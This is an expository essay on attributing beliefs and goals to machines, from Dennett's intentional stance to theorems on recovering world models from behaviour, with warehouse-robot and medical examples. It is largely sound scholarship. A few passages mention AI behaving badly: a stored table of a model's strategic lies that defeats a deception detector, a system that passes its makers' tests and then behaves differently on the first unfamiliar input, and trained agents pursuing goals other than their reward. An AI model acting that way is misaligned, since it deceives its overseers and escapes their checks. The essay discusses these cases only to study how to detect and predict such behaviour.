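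The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively, and sometimes necessary in order to express what one knows about its state. For example, an engineer who knows that the robot has received the new address, but not where or in what form the robot stores it, can say "It knows the parcel goes to bay 7". McCarthy's test was whether the ascription helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Such ascriptions are easiest to define for a system whose workings are well understood, such as a thermostat, and most useful for one whose structure is largely unknown, such as a large neural network.

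### Having beliefs, and being usefully described by them

Dennett also holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, across a great many cases, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Goldstein and Lederman applied it to language models in 2025. Their definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), is that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when an observer could predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

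Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism requires no particular internal structure, intelligence or consciousness, so very simple creatures can meet the definition.

A more cautious observer can claim only that the description is useful. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* takes this position on chatbots. It applies the intentional stance to each conversation separately, for practical purposes, and posits no lasting self behind it. Smolin and Wilder also set aside whether interpretationism is true, and grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

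The stronger claim competes with theories on which beliefs depend on what is inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that use a language model to act and keep a written memory. If beliefs are internal representations, the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in that memory. An interpretationist instead considers whether the agent's behaviour makes sense as a whole. For example, one agent has a long series of conversations in a day, and plans for a party gradually form. Little connects these conversations unless the agent has the goal of holding a party. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for reading beliefs off a network's internals are too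 fragile to rely on, and want to ground claims about its beliefs in behaviour.

We can predict where the robot will go next without settling this dispute, because the weaker claim is enough for prediction. Some of the standard objections to Dennett do not apply to that claim.

### Thermostats and lecterns

One objection is that the stance applies to far too many things. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, which it does. Dennett replies that he learned nothing from this prediction, because he already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

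The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because "it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough" is a real prediction that comes true. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very poor sort of believer. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, it can believe only that some A is too F or too G. Each addition to the device, such as an eye that can detect people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, or the ability to buy its own fuel, would leave fewer other jobs it could be doing and make its beliefs more definitely about the temperature of this room.

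That is a reasonable account of how a complex system's beliefs can be richer than a simple one's. It doesn't identify a point where real belief begins, and Dennett thinks there is no such point. The reply about the lectern is more useful for prediction. Its test is whether the attribution lets the observer forecast anything they couldn't forecast before. An engineer who understands the thermostat's wiring can forecast nothing more by attributing beliefs to it.

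### A lookup table that talks

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It behaves as if it understood the conversation, but it does no thinking. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a modern version, in which someone stores a language model's outputs for a huge set of inputs in a table and then uses only the table to reply. Some of the stored replies might look like strategic lies, but nobody could find the lying by examining the table's internals, because there would presumably be no pattern to find.

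One reply is that no such machine could exist. English carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sensible ways to write the first 300 letters of a conversation, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes a similar point about brains, though not in answer to Block. He argues that a small increase in what a system has to handle can multiply the internal complexity it needs. Since the brain stays compact while it keeps learning new things, it must work by economical principles that it can extend to new cases. On this argument, a machine of practical size that talks sensibly about almost anything isn't looking up its answers.

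This reply shows that good behaviour is strong evidence against a lookup table, but Block was asking what belief is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. An interpretationist must either accept the table as a believer or add a condition about its internal workings. An observer who only wants forecasts can treat the table as a believer while the conversation stays within it, because whoever or whatever produced the entries made them coherent. The table has no replies to anything else. A smaller table with some general machinery behind it would be more worrying in practice, since it could pass every test its makers thought of and then behave differently on the first unfamiliar input.

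### Agents that fall short of rationality

Real systems forget things and contradict themselves, so Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward. An observer who expects some predictions to fail can allow for that, as a gambler does when choosing odds, and still benefit from making them. In bad cases, such as self-deception, he concedes that the stance doesn't clearly determine what the person believes, and he thinks there is then no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has.

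The risk is that an observer can explain away any failed prediction by adding another odd belief. In Dennett's example, someone insists that a woman didn't think the gun was loaded, because a fantasy of hers led her to mistake the bullets for chocolates in foil. Each added belief makes the description longer, until it is no shorter than a record of the behaviour itself. This limits such excuses, but only slowly and only when the record is long.

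Even the full record of an agent's behaviour may fit more than one interpretation. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella and both predict her behaviour well for years. Brown's account implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he got her restaurant order wrong. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes either account the true one. This is a problem for using such descriptions when the stakes are high, because two accounts that have predicted equally well can disagree about the case that matters most.

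Language models make it even harder to infer beliefs from actions. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which knowing two usually lets an observer guess the third. An animal's desires are fairly safe guesses (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so an observer can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both desires and beliefs are uncertain. Its apparent beliefs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and it may respond to a description of a situation by playing a part in it. Tests of belief attribution in language models suggest that the coherence of these apparent beliefs depends heavily on the model.

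### Words that bring too much with them

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts overhearing a speaker explain how to infer a language model's preferences from its decisions and its reported beliefs. Someone in the audience objected to the word "beliefs", since it isn't clear that language models have beliefs as people do. The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

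That is a fair answer to the complaint that "wants" is too grand a word, but the word also creates expectations. Someone who hears that a robot "wants" to reach bay 4 may expect it to be frustrated by delays or to resist being switched off. Nobody tested for either, and the observed journeys give no evidence of them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) partly defends such descriptions, arguing for treating knowledge, beliefs and desires as relatively undemanding attributions and for more caution over consciousness. Smolin and Wilder add that even when we can predict a language model's behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it, the model may form and revise those beliefs by quite different mechanisms from ours.

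Dennett's treatment of the thermostat suggests a remedy, which is to replace the familiar words with letters and see which predictions still follow. "The robot is in state F, and in state F it takes the shortest open route to the last address it received" predicts its turns as well as "wants" does, but doesn't suggest that the robot will mind being switched off. People don't talk like this, so finding out what they infer from the ordinary words requires experiments on their attributions.

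### A proof that every system has an interpretation

The complaint about thermostats can also be stated mathematically. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems an observer can describe as pursuing a goal in light of beliefs. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy, meaning how it responds to every possible sequence of inputs, but not its internal workings. No real observer knows that much about a system's behaviour. The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

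The observer then invents a world for the system, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. This world receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal for "success" or "no success", which the system can't see. The world represents the beliefs about its surroundings that the observer might attribute to the system, and the success signal represents the goal. The observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal together if the system's policy is optimal in the invented world, meaning that no other policy gives a higher chance of at least one success. This condition doesn't depend on the real environment, so the attributed beliefs can be wildly false.

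Under these rules, every system has at least one interpretation, though some interpretations are trivial. For example, if a system succeeds whatever it does, every policy is optimal, so even a rock can be interpreted as acting optimally.

A stricter requirement is a world in which the system's policy is the only optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs fix the behaviour completely. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a world exists exactly when the system is deterministic. For a deterministic system, the observer can invent a world where any departure from what the system actually does permanently removes all chance of success. This is impossible for a system that chooses at random. For example, if a robot tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances from always going left and always going right. At least one of those two policies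 must do as well as the coin toss or better, so the coin-tossing policy can be optimal but can't be the only optimal one.

A random policy can, however, be the only optimal one when the observer compares a system only with others that share its limitations. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home, and can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses both. If she exits with probability p each time, she gets home with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy among drivers without memory.

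The framework also shows how goals get mixed into beliefs. Suppose a robot has to get a message to a worker at least once. It sends the message by radio, which works nine times in ten, and gets no receipt. If the message arrived, the worker has gone to bay 4. If it didn't, the worker is still at bay 7. The robot has time for one trip. The worker is probably at bay 4, but the robot should go to bay 7. Going there raises the chance of success from 90% to 100%, while going to bay 4 leaves it at 90%, because a worker there already has the message.

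An observer who assumes that the robot goes wherever it thinks the worker is will conclude that it is sure the worker is at bay 7. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule for updating beliefs value-laden filtering. It updates the attributed belief by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, but also assumes that success has not happened yet. They prove that if an attribution fits an optimal policy now, the updated attribution will still fit after the next step. A second attribution is always available, in which success can happen only once and beliefs follow the ordinary Bayes' rule. On that reading, the robot thinks that the worker is probably at bay 4 and sees no point in going there. Both readings give the same behaviour, so observing the robot cannot distinguish them.

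McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone may not distinguish agents from everything else. They also say that their framework can't rank attributions, and that attributing the belief "I must do exactly this or fail" will rarely, if ever, help explain a real agent.

### Rival descriptions

Dennett's dots help to show what is wrong with that belief. Giving every possible frame a name and sending only the name would not get around his test, because there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so each name needs about 900 bits and nothing is saved. The invented world in which any departure means failure has the same defect, because the observer must know everything the system will do before writing that world down. As with the lectern, the observer chooses the beliefs to fit an answer they already had.

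Other attributions do help predict behaviour. Suppose the warehouse has 40 junctions, ten bays and 60 aisles, with at most one aisle blocked at a time. A full list of the robot's turns then has 40 × 10 × 61, or 24,400, entries. "It takes the shortest route it believes is open to the last address it received", together with a map, replaces the whole list. It also lets us predict the robot's turns when two aisles are blocked, which the list doesn't cover.

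Every agent fits some description in terms of goals and beliefs, so finding one that fits is not evidence of anything. The description is informative only if it predicts behaviour better than its rivals do, after accounting for its length and any excuses added to explain failed predictions. The rivals should include other goals and simple habits, such as turning left whenever the sensor reads "blocked". If two descriptions fit the record equally well, the engineer has to find a case where their predictions differ and write both predictions down in advance. Researchers have since tried to quantify this comparison by measuring goal-directedness.

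The result also depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who can read the robot's route-planning program can make the same forecasts more exactly from the program, so describing the robot's beliefs is only a convenient shorthand. A worker who has never seen the program may have no other way to predict where the robot will go.

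## Formal results on inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

An observer who describes an agent by its goal should be able to say how much this improves their predictions of the agent's behaviour. Researchers have found a way to measure that improvement. They have also worked out when behaviour is enough to infer the agent's goal or its model of the environment.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

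*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score. The observer proposes a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The score is how much better the observer could predict the agent's choices by assuming it pursues this goal imperfectly than by guessing at random.

This needs a model of imperfect pursuit. For a single decision, MacDermott and colleagues use an imaginary agent that takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). When β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more and more reliably. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the real agent except how well it does. The observer chooses the β that gives the best predictions:

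score = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that the imaginary agent takes action a in situation s, k is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the real agent does. For a series of decisions, the differences add up.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 90% of the time. The best imaginary agent also does so 90% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions. At 50% the score is zero, because the goal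 then predicts the mouse's moves no better than random guessing does.

This is the same kind of saving as in the shortened record of the warehouse robot's turns. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. The score is zero for any goal that the agent can't affect. Its maximum rises with the number of decisions, because a longer record can contain more evidence.

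A mouse that moves away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because such consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. Anyone who wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance can make the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

If the observer has no particular goal in mind, a program can search a large family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. When they made the region larger, and so easier to reach, the optimal policy's score for the official goal fell, but its score from the search stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so the hypothesis that it was heading for those squares predicted its moves better than the official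 goal did.

### What the score leaves open

The score compares a goal only with random guessing, not with other descriptions of the behaviour. If a simple habit usually takes the warehouse robot towards bay 4, bay 4 will score well as a goal, so an observer still has to test the habit separately.

The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. If utility functions can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. This is another form of the result that every system has an interpretation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the robot's location. They warn that scoring a language model on goals about the text it outputs would not be very insightful. But leaving out the variable that the agent cares about makes the score misleadingly low.

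The score also provably can't always separate means from ends. Suppose the robot's actions today affect next week's deliveries only through where the parcels are tonight. Then the robot is at least as goal-directed towards tonight's positions as towards next week's deliveries. An observer who suspects a distant goal can therefore look for evidence of it in earlier outcomes, but can't tell from that evidence which of the two the agent is ultimately after.

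Finally, the score describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment. A goal that scores well in autumn may do so only because it matches the real goal in autumn's conditions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues partly concede this by describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The lack of an objective measure matters less for predicting behaviour than for settling whether something really is an agent, because two observers who agree on the variables and the recorded behaviour can still compare one goal with another.

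### Why many rewards fit one policy

Finding the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour is an old problem in machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives points for what happens, and a program searches for the policy that earns the most points. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and a description of the environment, and searches for the reward function.

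Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000, and researchers have known since then that many reward functions fit the same policy. Suppose the warehouse robot always drives through the east doorway to bay 4. A reward for reaching bay 4 would explain this, but so would a reward for passing through the doorway, since anything the robot does afterwards is equally good. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. The early algorithms broke such ties by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which doesn't show that the chosen function is the right one.

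Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later divided the problem in two, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Reward functions that differ only in scale or by an added constant lead to the same best behaviour in every environment, so the ambiguity between them is harmless. Others, like those for the doorway and the bay, lead to the same best behaviour in one environment but not in another. An observer can tell these apart by watching the agent behave optimally in a class of environments that covers every way its actions might work. In the warehouse, the engineer could open another doorway closer to bay 4 and see whether the robot uses it.

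This solution assumes that the agent behaves optimally in all of those environments. If it makes mistakes, the observer has to work out which actions are mistakes.

### Separating preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's forgetfulness, bias and skill. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so more observation can't help.

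If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function is compatible with the agent's policy π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. An assistant that tried to serve the agent's preferences using π alone could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

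To see the difficulty, suppose the robot delivers parcels to bay 4 but always drives past the left turn at junction 9, where it misreads a worn sign. All of the following pairs fit its behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What a perfect planner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the shortest route, but misreads the sign at junction 9 | Points for reaching bay 4 quickly | Take the turn at junction 9 |
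| Makes the robot's actual moves, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | One point for each move the robot actually makes | Repeat the robot's moves, including the missed turn |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for each move the robot actually makes | Avoid every one of those moves |
| Reverses the reward, then plans as in the top row | Minus points for reaching bay 4 quickly | Keep the parcel away from bay 4 |

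The pairs give identical forecasts for the robot as it is now. The forecasts differ once someone changes one half of the pair and keeps the other, for example by giving the robot better planning software. The engineer then needs to know whether the missed turn was an error or part of the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. These pairs are simple because a short program for any pair that fits can be extended to produce them. Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, produces the robot's policy. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The pair in the bottom row is about as simple as the one in the top row because it only adds two minus signs. We therefore can't distinguish an agent's goal from its exact opposite by preferring simpler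 pairs.

This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct pair has a one-character name. The proof covers languages that can briefly express operations like "reverse the sign", which includes any language people would normally use.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the sensible pair is usually more complex than the degenerate ones, so that preferring simplicity would favour a wrong answer. They don't prove this, but they point out that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational. This argument is fairly persuasive for humans, but less so for a robot whose only flaw takes one sentence to describe. The result about opposite goals applies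 to both humans and the robot.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. A program that infers goals needs similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

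A common assumption is that agents pursue their goals but make random errors, as in the model behind the goal-directedness score with β kept positive. This rules out the planner that reverses the reward, but it fails when errors are systematic. If the robot misses the same turn every day, a program based on this assumption will infer that the robot prefers the longer route. Other researchers build in specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the strength of the bias together with the preferences. This works better if they choose the right biases, but otherwise the program can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

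More experiments can't replace these assumptions. If an observer knows how the robot plans, opening a new doorway can show which of two goals it has. Without that knowledge, a robot that doesn't use the doorway may not want to reach bay 4 sooner, or it may not have noticed the doorway.

### Finding the point where a choice switches

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's policy and environment to look for its goal. An observer who already knows the goal can instead use the goal and policy to look for the agent's model of the environment.

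Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains an early theorem of this kind, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024. In one example, an agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments. A hidden yes-or-no variable affects which treatment works. The experimenter sets this variable to "yes" with probability α, tells the agent α, and watches its choice as α changes. The agent switches treatments at the value of α where both look equally good to it.

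Suppose treatment B cures 40% of patients whatever the variable is, and treatment A can cure only patients for whom the variable is "yes". If the agent switches to A when α passes 0.5, it is acting as if A cures 80% of those patients, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Richens and Everitt repeated this across many changes to the environment, including some that hid information from the agent. They proved that if an agent does almost as well as possible under all of them, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. If its choices are optimal, the model is exact. Levine contrasts this with a thermostat, which will keep cooling a room that is already too cold if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat works only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, so it doesn't need a model of them. The theorem covers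 only decisions that don't alter the variables determining success, so it leaves out most of what a robot does.

### General agents and their world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents whose actions change their surroundings. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal may consist of several steps in order, and its depth is the number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

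Suppose the warehouse has a swing door, and the robot gets through it on 70% of its attempts. The engineer wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone, and gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- flash the left light, then try the door ten times and get through **at most k** times
- flash the right light, then try the door ten times and get through **more than k** times

The robot can't influence the door and can always come back to try again, so its chance of success depends only on which light it flashes first. A competent robot will choose the more likely alternative.

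The engineer starts with k at zero and raises it by one each time. At first the robot flashes right, because it will almost certainly get through more than zero times. When k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so it still flashes right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it flashes left. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. A perfect robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten attempts can't give a more precise estimate.

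A less reliable robot might choose the less likely alternative when the two are close, but in this example it would still switch at 7 with any failure rate below 0.38.

Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, and the opening signal adds one, so ten attempts have a depth of 21. For the swing door, the limits are:

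| Failure rate δ | Ten attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have quite accurate information about its environment if its success rate on very long goals stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the limit on the error for a perfect agent with ten attempts would be about 0.03, three times the probability. An agent can therefore be generally competent without knowing how often rare events happen, even though those events may matter most for safety.

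### Agents that only look one step ahead

The result also fails for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only handles goals that its next action must achieve, nothing about the size of any single probability can be inferred from its policy, even when its choices are perfect. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. It picks a door that opens 70% of the time over one that opens 60% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%.

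Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The longer goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare several successes with several failures, so its choice depends on the size of the probability.

### What the method recovers

The theorem recovers facts about the real environment because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. To learn what the agent believes, an observer must instead assume that the agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it. Richens and colleagues show that the observer can then use the same questions to recover that model, including its mistakes. For example, a robot that wrongly treats the door as opening 30% of the time will switch at 3.

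In both cases, the theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. It does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that anything inside the agent resembles a model. The theorem still goes further than the proof that every system has an interpretation, because that proof allows the attributed beliefs to be wildly false.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience and tried to recover the probabilities from their choices. With the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 for the shallowest goals to 0.031 for the deepest. With only 500 steps, it stayed near 0.155 even for very deep goals, presumably because the agents had learned the environment badly and the method recovered their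 errors. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked on average.

The experimenters designed these agents to plan with a model learned from experience. The experiment shows that the method can recover that model, but it doesn't test what the method would find in a large neural network that nobody designed to have one.

### Random agents and hidden states

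*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. One is that the agent acts deterministically. If its choices involve chance, the engineer looks for the point where it becomes more likely to flash left than right. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet the engineer learns nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with the limit on the error rising from 0.14 to about 0.32 for a perfect agent and ten attempts at the swing door.

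The other assumption is that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this, even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually try the door ten times. The agent needs knowledge only to decide which light to flash at the start.

The proof defines success by what actually happens, whether or not the agent can detect it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could succeed without knowing anything about the door. Real agents usually have to work from what they can observe, and they have deadlines, so this part of the result is less useful in practice than it may seem.

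Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The engineer can ask the robot to choose between getting through the door several times in a row and failing once. If the probability of getting through is 0.7, three successes in a row have a 34% chance, four have a 24% chance, and a single failure has a 30% chance. The robot will prefer three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. If the robot chooses perfectly, the engineer can infer from these two choices alone that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

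### Models that are accurate only in places

A robot may have an accurate model of its usual aisles and almost no model of the rest of the warehouse. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such unevenness is normal, so analysis should not start by assuming one failure rate for all goals. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

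This is consistent with the proof by Richens and colleagues, which uses only a small set of goals for any one probability. But it means an observer can't assume the agent is competent everywhere and then trust the whole recovered model. Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, meaning one result of taking a given action in a given state.

In their slightly different questions, the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With ten attempts at the swing door, seven successes have a 27% chance, six have 20% and eight have 23%. A perfect robot therefore prefers seven to six and seven to eight, so its probability of success on each attempt must be between 7/11 and 8/11. Guessing the midpoint, 0.68, guarantees an error of at most about 0.045, roughly a third of the earlier limit for ten attempts.

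The drawback is that this check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to compare with the agent's answers before certifying the transition. It therefore suits audits in a simulator or a well-studied test site, where the auditor knows how the environment works and wants to find out which parts of it the agent understands. The auditor can't use it to learn about an environment that nobody understands.

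Lu and colleagues tested the check in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. It often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. So the check helped predict where long plans would work, at least for an agent that planned its routes from a learned map.

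Lu and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy can mislead an observer who has no such external check. Suppose a robot keeps queueing for a goods lift that rarely comes. An observer who assumes the robot is competent can make sense of this with a model of the warehouse in which the lift usually comes. The paper shows that such a model exists whenever the agent performs badly enough on a set of goals, and that the model must be wrong about at least one transition. The robot might believe the false model, or it might know how rarely the lift comes and plan badly. The observer can't tell which from the policy alone, much as they can't tell from a missed turn whether it reflects a preference or an error.

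### When both the goal and the beliefs are unknown

All these methods for recovering a model assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. Levine notes that an observer cannot recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Trained agents often pursue something other than their training reward when their environment changes, so the observer cannot safely treat that reward as the goal.

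An observer is best placed when it can set the agent's goal. If the warehouse robot drives to bay 7, it may want to go there, or it may want to go to bay 4 but have a map with the two labels swapped. If orders determine the robot's goal, the observer can test this by ordering it to bay 7, because a robot with the swapped map would go to bay 4. But a robot with the swapped map that ignored orders and always wanted to go to bay 4 would drive to bay 7 again, just as an obedient robot with a correct map would.

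## Theorems on the limits of predicting an agent from its behaviour

To recover an agent's model of its environment, an observer has to set the agent's goals or change its surroundings and watch how its choices respond. This is often impossible. A hospital may have only a record of what an AI system prescribed and how the patients fared, but need to predict what the system will prescribe if something about the patients changes. Bellot and colleagues worked out what an observer can conclude with certainty from such a record. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent understands the environment it has worked in. Even then, the record often does not determine the agent's next decision.

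### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables on the list and from unmeasured background factors. No variable can help cause itself, directly or through other variables.

An intervention replaces one variable's rule and leaves the others unchanged. In Levine's example, someone who sees smoke should think a fire more likely, but someone who makes smoke with a smoke machine should not. The notation do(z) means that an intervention fixes the variable Z at the value z, which distinguishes this case from observing that Z has that value.

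Bellot and colleagues use two structural causal models with the same variables, one for the real environment and one for the agent's world model. The variables include the agent's decision, its context (the inputs it sees) and its measure of success Y, which runs from 0 to 1. The agent maximises Y according to its own model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues on general agents makes it reasonable to assume that capable agents have a world model.

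Let P_d be the probabilities of everything the observer records when the agent takes decision d. An agent is grounded if its model gives the same P_d as the real environment for every d. Such an agent is right about what tends to follow from its decisions, but it may be wrong about why. An observer who knows the agent's goal can compute its choice from the record as long as the environment stays the same, but this becomes difficult when the environment changes.

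### Two world models that choose opposite treatments

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure, which is either low or high, also affects recovery. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
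|---|---|---|
| High pressure, recovers | 40% | 20% |
| High pressure, does not recover | 0% | 20% |
| Low pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Low pressure, does not recover | 40% | 40% |

Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which raises everyone's blood pressure to the high level. Which treatment will the AI choose, given that it has information about the drug?

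The obvious forecast is A. It cures 60% of patients overall and B cures 40%. Among patients whose pressure is already high, A cures all of them and B only half. But Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit the record and lead to opposite choices. Each model divides patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe:

| Type | Usual pressure | Which treatment works at usual pressure | Which works at high pressure, in Model 1 | Which works at high pressure, in Model 2 |
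|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | A only | A only | A only |
| 2 | Low | A only | Neither | B only |
| 3 | Low | B only | A only | B only |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | A only | B only |
| **Total cured** | | A 60%, B 40% | A 80%, B 20% | A 40%, B 80% |

The models agree completely about patients at their usual blood pressure, so an AI with either model is grounded. An AI with Model 1 will prescribe A to patients on the second drug, while one with Model 2 will prescribe B. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with high blood pressure.

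The obvious forecast fails under Model 2 because a patient's type affects both their usual blood pressure and their response to treatment. As in the smoke machine example, patients whose pressure is naturally high may therefore respond differently from patients whose pressure is high because of a drug.

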